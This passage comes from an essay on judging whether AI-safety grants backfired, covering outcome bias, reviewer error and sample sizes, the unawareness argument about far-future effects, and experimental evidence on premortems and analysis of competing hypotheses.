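Outcome bias, which the Ministry of Defence warns its red teams about, affects judgments of whether a decision was good. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform a heart operation with an 8 per cent risk of death. The students knew everything relevant that the doctor had known, but they rated the decision as better when they read that the patient had lived than when they read that he had died. Students who were asked about this said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. Feldman and colleagues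 repeated the first of these studies in 2023 with about 700 people and again found outcome bias.

A verdict on whether an action helped or harmed has to take the outcome into account, so using hindsight is not a mistake. But hindsight bias can distort the estimate of what would have happened otherwise. After the boom, it may seem that somebody was bound to build ChatGPT, which supports Christiano's defence. It may also seem that RLHF's inventors should have seen the boom coming, which supports his critics. Because the bias can work in either direction, an evaluator can't correct every verdict by the same amount.

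Opinions given before the outcome was known are one safeguard. A commenter told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, had liked the RLHF paper. This surprised Ngo and moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time". Another commenter then explained that Yudkowsky was praising a follow-up paper, mainly for how it measured what goes wrong when researchers push the training too far. His praise is therefore weaker evidence that the whole project was a good bet.

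Hindsight can also mislead the foundation about its premortem. The staff will look perceptive if one of the fifteen risks they listed comes true, but if something else goes wrong, they will seem to have missed an obvious risk. They could guard against both errors by writing down how likely they think each risk is before they make the grant.

Marks adds that the results of action are easier to see than those of inaction, so people looking back tend to judge those who acted too favorably. In early 2023, a group of alignment researchers in Prague avoided writing up several ideas that might have made language models more capable. According to one commenter, the group got almost no credit for this.

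### What wrong verdicts cost

Mistaken verdicts make a backfire-prevention method harder to test, even when the mistakes are random. Suppose evaluators correctly judge 80 per cent of the decisions that backfired and 80 per cent of those that did not. If 20 of every 100 decisions backfire, evaluators will recognise 16 of them but also wrongly record 16 of the other 80 as backfires, for a reported rate of 32 per cent. If a premortem cuts the true rate to 10 per cent, they will recognise 8 backfires and add 18 false ones, for a reported rate of 26 per cent, so a fall of 10 percentage points will appear as a fall of 6.

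The premortem has halved the true rate, but the reported rates differ by only six percentage points. With the same formula and standards as before, the sample size becomes:

- first term: 1.96 × √(2 × 0.29 × 0.71) = 1.258
- second term: 0.842 × √(0.32 × 0.68 + 0.26 × 0.74) = 0.539
- n = (1.258 + 0.539)² ÷ 0.06² ≈ 897

The foundation would therefore need about 900 decisions in each group instead of 199. Coefficient Giving, at its 2025 pace, would take about eight years to make that many in total. The number grows quickly as verdicts become less reliable:

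| Verdicts that are right | Reported rate without premortem | Reported rate with premortem | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 199 |
| 90% | 26% | 18% | 420 |
| 80% | 32% | 26% | 897 |
| 70% | 38% | 34% | 2,260 |
| 60% | 44% | 42% | 9,620 |

An evaluator who knows that verdicts are 80 per cent accurate can calculate the true rates, but this correction does not reduce the number of decisions needed or identify which verdicts are wrong. Evaluators would report 26 backfires among 100 premortem grants, and 18 of those reports would be false. A foundation that studied all 26 to improve its checklist would mostly be learning from grants that had not backfired.

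Reviewers' mistakes are worse when they depend on whether a grant had a premortem. Suppose premortems are useless and 20 per cent of grants backfire with or without one. If reviewers who believe in premortems overlook half the backfires among grants that had one, premortems will seem to cut the rate to 10 per cent. A larger sample would only make this false result look more certain. The remedy is to remove, as far as possible, any mention of the premortem from the file before reviewers see it.

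A reviewer's errors can also be correlated. Suppose 60 grants in a sample each made AI more useful and slightly sped up its development. A reviewer who is wrong about whether faster AI is bad could misjudge all 60 for the same reason. The calculation above assumes independent errors, so in that case even 900 decisions per group would be too few.

### Reviewers who disagree

Using several reviewers can reduce error. If three reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 90 per cent of the time, and the sample needed in each group falls from 897 to about 430. With five such reviewers, it falls to about 310. But reviewers who share Habryka's view of the race between companies would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would help little.

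The foundation should therefore choose reviewers with opposed views, but it will have trouble finding any who are both well informed and independent. Marks works for Anthropic, and Ngo has worked for two of the companies he criticises. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, announced in 2026 that Christiano was joining its board. A critic responded to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* by writing that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with low integrity. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people who know what happened inside the companies, so it seems better to include reviewers with different ties and disclose those ties publicly.

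Disagreement between reviewers also puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, even if nobody knows which verdicts are correct. If there is a right answer and two reviewers give opposite verdicts on a grant, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree about 40 per cent of grants, their average accuracy is at most 80 per cent. It could be much lower, because they may also agree on wrong verdicts.

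Asking each reviewer the four questions separately, before they discuss the case, would help show where they disagree. They may agree that a laboratory used a clean test result in its publicity but disagree about whether regulators would otherwise have investigated the model. The foundation would then know to interview the regulators. If the reviewers agree about the facts and disagree only about whether a faster release was bad, more interviews will not help.

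Much of the argument between Christiano and Habryka over the $10 billion disappeared once they agreed on what counted as AI investment. Their estimates of the delay still differed several-fold, but the reasons were clearer. Part of the gap came from Habryka's guess that each extra dollar did three to five times as much to speed up general AI as other money in the field. Researchers could at least investigate that guess by tracing where the money went.

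The foundation would do better to analyse all its grants twice, once with each side's verdicts, than to count only the backfires that both sides recognise. Those are probably the most obvious ones, which a premortem may be unusually good at catching. Suppose premortems cut backfires from 30 to 15 per cent by one side's verdicts and from 10 to 5 per cent by the other's. If both samples are large enough, the foundation has good evidence that the method works and doesn't have to decide which side is right. If premortems help by one side's verdicts and hurt by the other's, the foundation will have to decide which effects it counts as good before deciding whether to keep using premortems.

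## Whether the overall effect can be known at all

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that, even with more information, reviewers could not make a reasonable guess about whether a grant's overall effect was good if the goal is impartial, meaning that it counts everyone's welfare equally, however distant they are in space or time. Many AI funders have such a goal, and reviewers who disagree about a grant usually still assume that they could make this guess with enough information. DiGiovanni's argument starts from what he calls unawareness, meaning that people have thought of many of an action's possible consequences only vaguely or not at all.

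### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni developed the argument in a series of essays that includes *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He restated it in *Cluelessness* (2026) with three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person must expect it to have better total consequences. Roughly, they must expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would rate it higher.
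2. If their understanding of those consequences is coarse enough, they have no basis for expecting either action to come out ahead, or for expecting a tie.
3. Our understanding of any two actions' consequences is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

The foundation faces more than ordinary uncertainty about its testing grant, because it cannot list every possible outcome and its value, as a gambler can for a roll of a die. One outcome it might list, "a misaligned AI takes over", covers both a world where the AI destroys everything people value and one where it leaves them 1 per cent of the reachable universe. Nobody has thought of some of the other outcomes. DiGiovanni argues that any single number for the value of such a grant would be arbitrary, so he uses a range. He counts one action as better than another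 only if it has a higher expected value under every set of probabilities consistent with the evidence, which philosophers call the maximality rule.

*A Note Against the Maximality Rule* (2026), by a forum user called JohannWolfgang, describes someone who puts the chance that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk at anywhere from 45 to 65 per cent. Suppose a pause does one unit of good if it reduces the risk and one unit of harm if it doesn't. Its expected value then ranges from −0.10 to +0.30, so the maximality rule favours neither option. Someone who settled on 55 per cent would get +0.10 and favour the pause. This differs from a tie, which a small extra benefit would break, because adding 0.05 to every expected value still leaves a range from −0.05 to +0.35.

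DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing damage even if their aims are bad. He guesses that work on it could do anything from lowering the chance of a permanent AI takeover by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1, since it might make companies complacent. He admits that he made the numbers up, but thinks nothing would justify a narrower range.

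An obvious reply is that the unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer session held that July, a reader compared them to an urn that contains, for every coin biased one way, another equally biased the other way. Someone who draws a coin doesn't know which way it is biased, but the chance of heads is still 50 per cent. DiGiovanni accepts this for the urn but thinks unknown consequences are different, because there are reasons to expect them to be lopsided without knowing in which direction. For example, people who like to act may think of more reasons for acting, while cautious people may think of more reasons against. Someone who believes a rational person must always put a number on the chances will say that these biases average out too. Much of the dispute is about whether that belief is correct,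 which more evidence about AI would not settle.

### No test against the far future

The argument does not imply that nothing matters. In *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), Toby Crisford considers the pragmatic response that if the argument leaves us no reason to choose anything, we may as well assume it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that we would still have other reasons for our choices, such as rules against dishonesty and virtues like compassion.

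If DiGiovanni is right, nobody can justifiably judge whether an action's effect on the long-run future is good or bad overall, so someone testing a method for preventing backfire would have no backfire rates to compare. Holding a premortem is also an action, so nobody could justifiably say whether its overall effect was good.

Rejecting the argument does not make the method testable. A funder may be entitled to a best guess about how a grant will affect the next million years, but nobody will ever observe the result. Checking whether premortems lead to grants that look better by the evaluator's best guesses would only test premortems against the evaluator's own opinions.

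Ben West, a questioner in the July session, asked DiGiovanni whether this was the real difficulty. DiGiovanni said the main problem was that nobody yet has a good enough theory. In principle, such a theory could justify a preference even if nobody ever observed far-future value. Engineers reason this way about nuclear waste stores designed to last thousands of years, but they can rely on well-tested physics. Even if AI made forecasts a few years ahead much more accurate, DiGiovanni doubts that this accuracy would carry over to the far future. His earlier essay *Should you go with your best guess?* similarly argues that forecasters' record in geopolitics doesn't settle how precise anyone's beliefs should be in unfamiliar territory.

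### Unconceived risks and misjudged ones

DiGiovanni supports his third premise partly with history. People trying to do good have repeatedly found considerations that seemed to change whether their work did more good or harm, so he expects that others remain undiscovered. One of his examples is early campaigning about the dangers of advanced AI, which may have helped inspire the laboratories that now build it.

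West asked for the clearest example of such a reversal, where people had been confident that something was good, learned of a new consideration, and became confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni thought this standard was too strict, because a change from "probably good, but very uncertain" to "probably bad, but very uncertain" is also evidence that the first verdict was fragile. He still offered one case that might meet it. Campaigns against eating beef look good for animals until one considers that people may switch to smaller animals, such as chickens, and that many more of them suffer to produce the same amount of food.

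West replied that people had known about both risks for years. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the danger of drawing attention to a harmful technology, and West remembered someone arguing in 2015 that an AI safety institute was doing harm for that reason. West thought he had read about the problem with small animals in a post from 2007. In his view, people had "mis-estimated a known risk factor". He added that effective altruists once talked a lot about finding considerations that would change everything, but their discussions now mostly sound like more precise versions of those from 2016. This fits Schmied's remark that all eight items on his list of possible harms had been familiar for years.

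DiGiovanni answered that many of these were cases of coarse awareness, in which people knew vaguely that their work might backfire but gave the risk too little weight because they had not pictured the specific ways it could happen. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the historical argument. If a badly weighed risk counts as a form of unawareness, the historical record would look the same whether many large surprises lie ahead or people are bad at weighing what they already know.

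Another participant thought effective altruism was too young to provide good examples, and suggested gunpowder. Alchemists discovered it while looking for a way to live for ever, and could hardly have foreseen modern warfare. West found such historical cases less compelling than they first appear, but agreed that a lack of examples so far does not rule out future reversals.

The distinction matters a great deal for checklists and premortems. Suppose a laboratory misuses one of the testing organisation's results, and the foundation looks back at its premortem notes:

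- **Misjudged.** The staff listed this exact misuse but gave it a 2 per cent chance. They can compare their past estimates with what happened, or ask outsiders for odds, and do better next time.
- **Known only vaguely.** The notes say "might cause complacency", which is too general to change the grant. A better procedure would make the staff name who might become complacent and what they would then do.
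- **Unconceived.** Nobody anywhere had thought of the harm, so no checklist could have included it.

A premortem can bring out a harm that only one person in the room has thought of, as it did with Klein's silent developer, but not one that nobody there can imagine. If the funder keeps dated lists of the harms people raise, it can later count how many of the harms that occurred were on them. Someone with no stake in the method should judge the matches, because "might cause complacency" can be stretched to fit almost anything. The count would understate the number of harms nobody foresaw, since it leaves out those that nobody has noticed yet.

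West developed his side of the exchange in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026). He treats most unawareness as unfinished thinking. Anyone who knows that people replace beef with chicken, and that chickens are small, has the facts but may not have put them together. If people tend to think of the biggest considerations first, later ones should change their minds less and less. Let v be the estimated advantage of one action over another, and s the typical size of the change that further thought would make to that estimate. Then the chance that further thought reverses the ranking is at most:

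1 ÷ [1 + (v ÷ s)²]

With an advantage of 10, the limit is 20 per cent if the expected change is 5, but 80 per cent if the expected change is 20, which is too high to be reassuring. The formula holds for any distribution, as long as people cannot predict which way they will change their minds.

West compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which searches longer when its preferred move has recently changed. Pedro Afonso objected that chess programs can rely on their rules of thumb because new positions resemble ones they were trained on, while the future may not resemble the past. West replied that the inequality does not depend on familiarity, but conceded that the estimate of s does depend on it. He also accepts that a person's best guess may be quite bad even when further thought would not change it. A foundation could use his idea to decide when to end a premortem, for instance after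 three rounds of discussion in which nobody's view of the grant has changed, though views might also stop changing because the team lacks imagination.

### Objections from the essay competition

West's essay was one of 76 entries in a competition that the Effective Altruism Forum ran in summer 2026 for critiques of the unawareness argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the entries did not significantly change the judges' minds and that nobody won the top prize of up to $50,000. This outcome is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and credits another judge, Jesse Clifton, with key points in the argument.

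The winner, Elliott Thornley, accepts much of DiGiovanni's framework in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) but tries to show that it still supports some preferences. Suppose option A pays 100 if some claim is true, option B pays 100 if it is false, and option C pays 40 either way. Someone who can say only that the claim's probability is between 10 and 90 per cent cannot rank A above C, or B above C. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth 50 on average whatever the probability, so it beats C. Thornley concludes that people should avoid options that are not best under any reasonable probabilities, and choose one that is uniquely best under some.

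Clifton called the argument neat but thought this was very thin support for an action. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. It is also hard to identify the options to avoid. Thornley had proposed comparing each action with slight variants, such as a $5.00 donation with donations of $4.99 and $5.01. After a commenter found a flaw, Thornley agreed that this test did not work and fell back on one that is much harder to apply.

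Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, criticises the maximality rule itself in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), because a single set of probabilities can turn "better" into "no verdict", however many others support the action. He proposes measuring how strongly the range favours an action instead. One score he suggests divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The pause in the earlier example has a midpoint of 0.10 and a half-width of 0.20, so it scores 0.5 against doing nothing, which is valued at zero. At a score of 1, the whole range would be at or above zero.

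Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse which one scores higher. Vinding accepts this but finds it less troubling than what the maximality rule implies. DiGiovanni's objection seems more serious to me in practice because it concerns where the numbers come from. He sees no reason to think that the top of the range is further from zero than the bottom. If the lower end of the pause's range were −0.30 instead of −0.10, the pause's score would fall from 0.5 to zero.

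The other second-placed essay, by a writer using the name Impartial Partially, defends a form of bracketing, which means basing decisions on the consequences one can assess and setting the others aside. This version considers whether an action would be better or worse for each person separately, and ignores the people for whom nobody can tell. DiGiovanni moved somewhat towards this version but doubts that it will guide action. A donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and he sees no way to weigh the benefits against the harms.

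If any of these objections succeeds, the foundation may have better grounds for choosing between grants, but it still won't be able to test its premortem against observations of the far future.

### A bounded question

A funder can ask the narrower question of whether an action harmed its stated goal within a stated period. For the testing grant, the funder might ask whether, by the end of 2031, the grant had led the five largest laboratories to release more models without adequate checks than they otherwise would have. Karnofsky similarly agreed that 60/40 odds are more reasonable for narrower aims.

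DiGiovanni's 2025 essay distinguishes two conditions an action must meet to do good overall. The first, outcome robustness, is that changing the action's target is good. The second, implementation robustness, is that the action moves the target in the intended direction without side effects that outweigh the benefit. Answering the bounded question mainly shows whether the action moved its target.

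Evaluators can investigate a narrower question, such as how a grant affects which models laboratories release by 2031 and what checks each model has. They can record the releases and checks, and staff can forecast those figures before making the grant and score the forecasts in 2031. Reviewers who disagree about whether faster AI is good can still reach a verdict, because the question specifies which effects count and over what period. Evaluators still can't observe what would have happened without the grant, and they have few grants to study, but better records and larger samples can reduce both problems.

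DiGiovanni accepts intuitive comparisons when people understand how an action works and have often succeeded in similar cases. A question about laboratories over five years only partly meets these conditions, but it meets them far better than a question about the whole future, so his argument allows some intuitive judgments about it.

The bounded question leaves out whatever happens after the closing date, so a method that delays harm can look as good as one that prevents it. Suppose premortems cut the number of grants that backfire within five years from 20 in 100 to 10. If five of those ten avoided backfires happen in year seven instead, premortems have prevented only five. A funder can check for this by looking again at a sample of old grants after the closing date.

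It also leaves out side effects on other goals, such as the loss of researchers from other safety work. The foundation can add a few of these harms to the question before it makes the grant, but only those somebody has already thought of.

Answering the question also doesn't show whether the goal was worth pursuing. If careful laboratories delay their releases and a reckless one takes the lead, the grant could meet its target and still make a catastrophe more likely. A funder that trusts its best guesses can weigh that possibility and treat the bounded result as one piece of evidence about the long run. A funder persuaded by DiGiovanni cannot use the result that way, but it might still want to know whether its grant had exposed people alive today to a danger it had promised to reduce.

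## What trials of premortems and intelligence-analysis techniques measured

Psychologists, engineers and intelligence researchers have tested premortems and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on tasks that people can finish in an afternoon. In one trial, teams looked for faults in a plan to upgrade a torpedo. In another, analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a stranger belonged to. The researchers could randomly assign people to use the method and score the answers soon afterwards, so they avoided most of the obstacles an AI funder faces.

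Most of the trials tested only whether a method finds risks, not whether it changes plans or improves outcomes. Several measured something else, such as how confident people felt. Only one trial of premortems, with army cadets, recorded how well people carried out their plans.

### Longer lists of risks

In the 1989 experiment that Klein cites, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington counted the reasons people gave for an event but did not judge their quality. People gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they imagined that the event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. A later review of premortems at a nuclear site relies on Klein's looser account and describes the result as an increase of up to 30 per cent in the ability to identify risks.

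If the effect were the same size for the foundation's testing grant, an ordinary discussion would have produced eleven or twelve risks instead of fifteen. The premortem was worth holding if the extra three or four included the misuse of clean test results, but it added little if they were variations on risks the staff would have listed anyway.

The size of the increase also depends on what people would do instead. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with an exercise in imagining the worst case. Among 72 people who evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the two exercises produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. Among 82 people who evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The kinds of reasons differed between the exercises in both experiments, so the choice of exercise may affect what a team notices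 even when the number of reasons is similar.

The nuclear review, EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), has the most detailed field record. EFCOG is a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy. The review covers 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The teams listed 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, and a typical session took about three hours. Of the 425 risks in the projects' final official registers, 313, or 74 per cent, came from premortems. The rest came from later activity-by-activity reviews of each project.

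The 74 per cent overstates how well the premortem worked, because the premortem came first and so was credited with every obvious risk. Suppose two techniques each catch 64 per cent of a project's risks, independently of each other. Out of every 100 risks, the first would find 64 and the second would add 64 per cent of the remaining 36, or about 23. The first technique would then account for about 74 per cent of the register only because the team used it first. The later reviews also found much the same mix of serious and minor risks as the premortems had.

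Facilitators in these premortems ask the team to imagine a project that is far over budget and behind schedule and is facing lawsuits. Budgets, schedules and lawsuits all leave records, so EFCOG could have checked whether projects with premortems had smaller overruns, shorter delays or fewer lawsuits. It looked only at how quickly the teams found risks and what kinds they found.

Other organisations may leave no records to study. Practitioners who had used premortems in government wrote for the Atlantic Council (2017), a think tank, that they did so quietly, in a trusted group and "without a written record". They feared leaks to the press or Congress, and feared that some participants would use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. These precautions are understandable, but they prevent anyone from checking later which warnings came true. A private foundation has less to fear from a leak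 and could at least keep a sealed copy of its warnings.

### Lower confidence

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for H1N1 (swine flu) and compared five ways of evaluating it. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after a premortem as after listing either pros and cons or only cons. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

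A fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. People often are, but nobody knew how likely this plan was to succeed. If its true chance of success was 60 per cent, a student whose confidence fell from 80 to 60 per cent became more accurate, while one whose confidence fell from 60 to 40 per cent became less accurate. The experiment's measure would count both changes equally in the premortem's favour.

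The recovery is even harder to interpret, because the students may have repaired real weaknesses in the plan or may just have felt better for having written something down. The foundation's staff could also mistake reassurance for improvement. Adding their condition on how the testing organisation words its results would make them more comfortable with the grant whether or not any laboratory took notice of it.

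Smaller experiments have confirmed the fall in confidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach, which required everyone to change their email password within five days. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than students who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference, so the result doesn't show that one person can get the same effect as a team.

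The largest experiments had less favorable results. *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports four studies with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined doing badly and listed the reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

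The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They did no more than the other participants to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction.

This evidence is discouraging, and there is little other evidence on whether premortems lead people to change their plans. The tasks may partly explain the results, since a basketball fan can't help a team win. Participants also worked alone, and nobody was responsible for following up on what they wrote. The US Army adds a step that makes someone responsible for each cause of failure, which may do more to change plans than imagining the failure does.

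The finding about blame is particularly relevant to AI strategy because many causes of failure are outside a funder's control. The foundation's staff might write "a laboratory acted in bad faith" or "the government changed". Both could be accurate, but neither would help the staff decide what to do about the grant. A facilitator could ask what the foundation would have done differently if it had known about each outside cause.

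### A torpedo and some army cadets

Gallop and colleagues (2016) came closer to testing whether a premortem finds the right risks. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, assigned them at random to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. A proximity fuse sets off the warhead when it is near a target. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some of the most serious risks.

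Senior academics then marked the results without knowing which technique a team had used. They scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each proposed change for creativity and usefulness. Only items that scored above 70 on both scales counted as good. According to *The premortem*, teams using the premortem found more good risks, proposed more effective changes, and were better at naming the risks the real planners had missed. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of its hypothesis tests.

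This is probably the best evidence that premortems improve what a team finds, because the academics compared the lists with what had gone wrong. But the 101 people, in teams of four to six, formed only 17 to 25 teams, or about ten for each technique, and all of them worked on the same plan. In the comparison with history, teams also gained credit for naming real faults but lost little for false alarms. The plausibility scores would have marked down absurd risks, but not sensible-sounding ones that never happened.

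It is also unclear which part of the premortem helped. Premortem teams imagine failure, but they also begin by writing in silence. Brainstorming teams usually talk from the start, so talkative people can hold everyone else up. If the benefit came from the silent writing, the foundation could get it by asking staff to write down ordinary worries on their own before the meeting.

Nobody carried out the improved torpedo plans, but in a 2017 experiment at Michigan Technological University, 52 army cadets worked in teams to plan and carry out six timed field exercises. They used a short premortem for half of the exercises and the standard military way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach. They took no longer to plan or to carry out the exercises.

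Each team used both methods, so differences in how careful the teams were cannot easily explain the result. But avoiding fouls is only part of success, and the teams did not finish any faster. Cadets also act on the premortem within minutes, while they still remember its warnings, whereas the people who run the foundation's testing organisation may never have seen the list of risks, and the important decision about a test result may come in year four.

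### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has had stricter tests, partly because intelligence researchers became impatient with how little the agencies had done. Artner and colleagues found that American agencies had barely evaluated their structured techniques, and also carried out a small review of intelligence reports. The minority of reports that used such techniques considered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than the others. But analysts choose when to use a technique, and may use one more often when the question is already broad. In some reports, the reviewers could not follow the logic behind the technique or identify its key assumptions.

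Mandeep Dhami, David Mandel and their colleagues avoided the problem of choice by running a randomised trial of 50 British intelligence analysts. Two articles, from 2018 and 2019, report the results. Reviews sometimes cite them separately, but *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) makes clear that they describe the same 50 people, so they count as one trial.

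Half the analysts received ACH training just before the task and had to use the technique. The rest worked however they liked and received the training afterwards. All of them read about a stranger from a region with four tribes, and were told the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. The researchers calculated from these figures that the correct probabilities of the stranger belonging to each of the four tribes were about 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

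| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between how useful analysts rated each clue and its real value | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random guesses would have been wrong by 33 points on average, so neither group did well. The ACH group did slightly worse on accuracy and on making its probabilities add up, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for ACH's effect on the average error runs from a 2-point reduction to an 11-point increase. The trial therefore makes a useful benefit on this task unlikely, but it does not establish that ACH does harm. The researchers would have needed about 85 analysts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they saw.

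The last row of the table shows that analysts who used ACH were much better at telling which clues were useful, but their final estimates were no better. An evaluator who had measured only how well they judged the clues would have recommended the technique.

The scoring rule may explain part of this. An analyst using ACH rates each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with an explanation) to 2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative ratings and favours the explanation whose total is closest to zero. Suppose the foundation wants to know whether laboratories welcomed its testing organisation out of real caution or for publicity. Four pieces of evidence strongly support caution and one counts strongly against it, so caution scores −2. One piece weakly supports publicity, one counts weakly against it and three are neutral, so publicity scores −1. ACH therefore favours publicity,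 although it has almost no support.

Most analysts in the ACH group did not follow this rule strictly, and 80 per cent of the control group drew up a table like ACH's without being told to. The two groups therefore worked more alike than planned, and the trial is better evidence about the value of ACH training than about the value of setting out evidence in a table. But an agency or foundation that adopts ACH would get the same partial compliance. In another trial, with 191 law students, only about a third of those trained in ACH said they had used its table, and ACH did not change the students' estimates of how likely a suspect was to be guilty.

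In the trial of analysts, the researchers also adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 per cent. This reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the gap between the groups. The adjustment takes no training and very little time, and it improved accuracy more than the structured technique did. It is therefore an alternative to structured techniques, whose defenders often say that the only alternative is to leave analysts to their intuition.

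### Vaguer evidence

A supporter of ACH could object that real analysts never get exact figures for every clue. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) addressed this objection in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, using 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. Each participant judged six cases of graffiti, estimating how likely the suspect was to be a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was deliberately vague. A background check might find one explanation "likely", and informants were graded for reliability on NATO's scale.

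These cases had no right answers, so the experiment measured whether people's judgments were consistent. Participants first gave probabilities for words such as "likely". The researchers could then use each participant's figures to work out what that person should have concluded.

ACH brought no advantage on any of these measures. Across both groups, people chose the explanation they had rated more probable only 74 per cent of the time. The researchers also included pairs of cases with identical evidence but the two explanations swapped. Estimates within a pair differed by 22 percentage points on average with ACH and by 18 without it, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance.

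In the ACH group, evidence that a participant considered no better than a coin toss still affected the ratings about a third as much as evidence the participant considered certain. This could matter to a funder, because a rumour that a laboratory plans to misuse test results might deserve no weight, but someone has to rate it once it has its own row in the table.

The participants were not analysts, and they were introduced to ACH by a single slide followed by instructions at each step, so a supporter could reasonably say that they never learned the technique properly. The 50 British analysts were properly trained, but their task was artificial. The two experiments have different weaknesses and neither found a benefit, but no trial has yet combined trained analysts, realistic evidence and a known answer.

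Dhami and colleagues tested only the layout of ACH, which puts explanations in columns and evidence in rows. They looked at its effect on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an idea over evidence against it. They gave 161 university staff and students the same evidence as ordinary text, in ACH's layout, or in a table with ACH's rows and columns swapped. The share who chose the answer that suggested they had relied only on supporting evidence was 67 per cent with text, 62 per cent with ACH's layout and 39 per cent with the swapped table.

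The result suggests that nobody had tested even the basic layout of the technique before agencies taught it to thousands of analysts, though one experiment is not enough to justify redesigning it. Dhami and colleagues also gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Only 19 per cent relied solely on supporting evidence, and 66 per cent weighed evidence on both sides. If other analysts are similar, most of them do not have the fault that ACH is meant to correct.

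### Two reviews of ACH

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. He reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies on 12 core techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In a 2017 article based on this work, he described the evidence for ACH as highly credible. A 2023 review by another researcher agreed about brainstorming and devil's advocacy but found no empirical support for ACH.

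The dates explain much of the disagreement. The 2023 review cites four experiments on ACH, and three of them came out in 2019 or 2020, too late for Coulthart to include. The earlier studies were often tiny, and several had no proper control group. One from 2008 divided 24 people among four conditions.

The reviews also depended on different measures of success. The early experiments mostly measured whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, and a reviewer who accepts that measure can find some encouraging results. Even the 2008 study found a reduction among non-analysts, though not among analysts. The later trials measured whether people's conclusions became more accurate or consistent. A technique can reduce confirmation bias without making conclusions more accurate or consistent, for instance by making people so wary of supporting evidence that they ignore good evidence.

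Coulthart's findings also give a reason to doubt ACH. His review concluded that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against an explanation, and his experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. ACH's scoring rule instead ignores supporting evidence and weights the rest only crudely. Coulthart also found that working face to face makes people less creative, which supports starting a premortem with silent writing.

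The later trials deserve more weight because they were larger, had control groups and measured something closer to what an agency wants. A funder choosing between the methods has somewhat better reason to appoint a devil's advocate than to fill in an ACH table. But neither review shows that a devil's advocate would improve a grant. Coulthart surveyed 80 intelligence analysts, and a third of them said they never used structured techniques.

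### Training people instead

An organisation could also try to improve its staff's judgment in general. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this approach with people who assess risks such as floods, pandemics and terrorism for a European government. The researchers ran the trial at a conference attended by 71 of these analysts. 56 completed it, more than half of the country's national risk analysts. The researchers also gave the training to 118 master's students.

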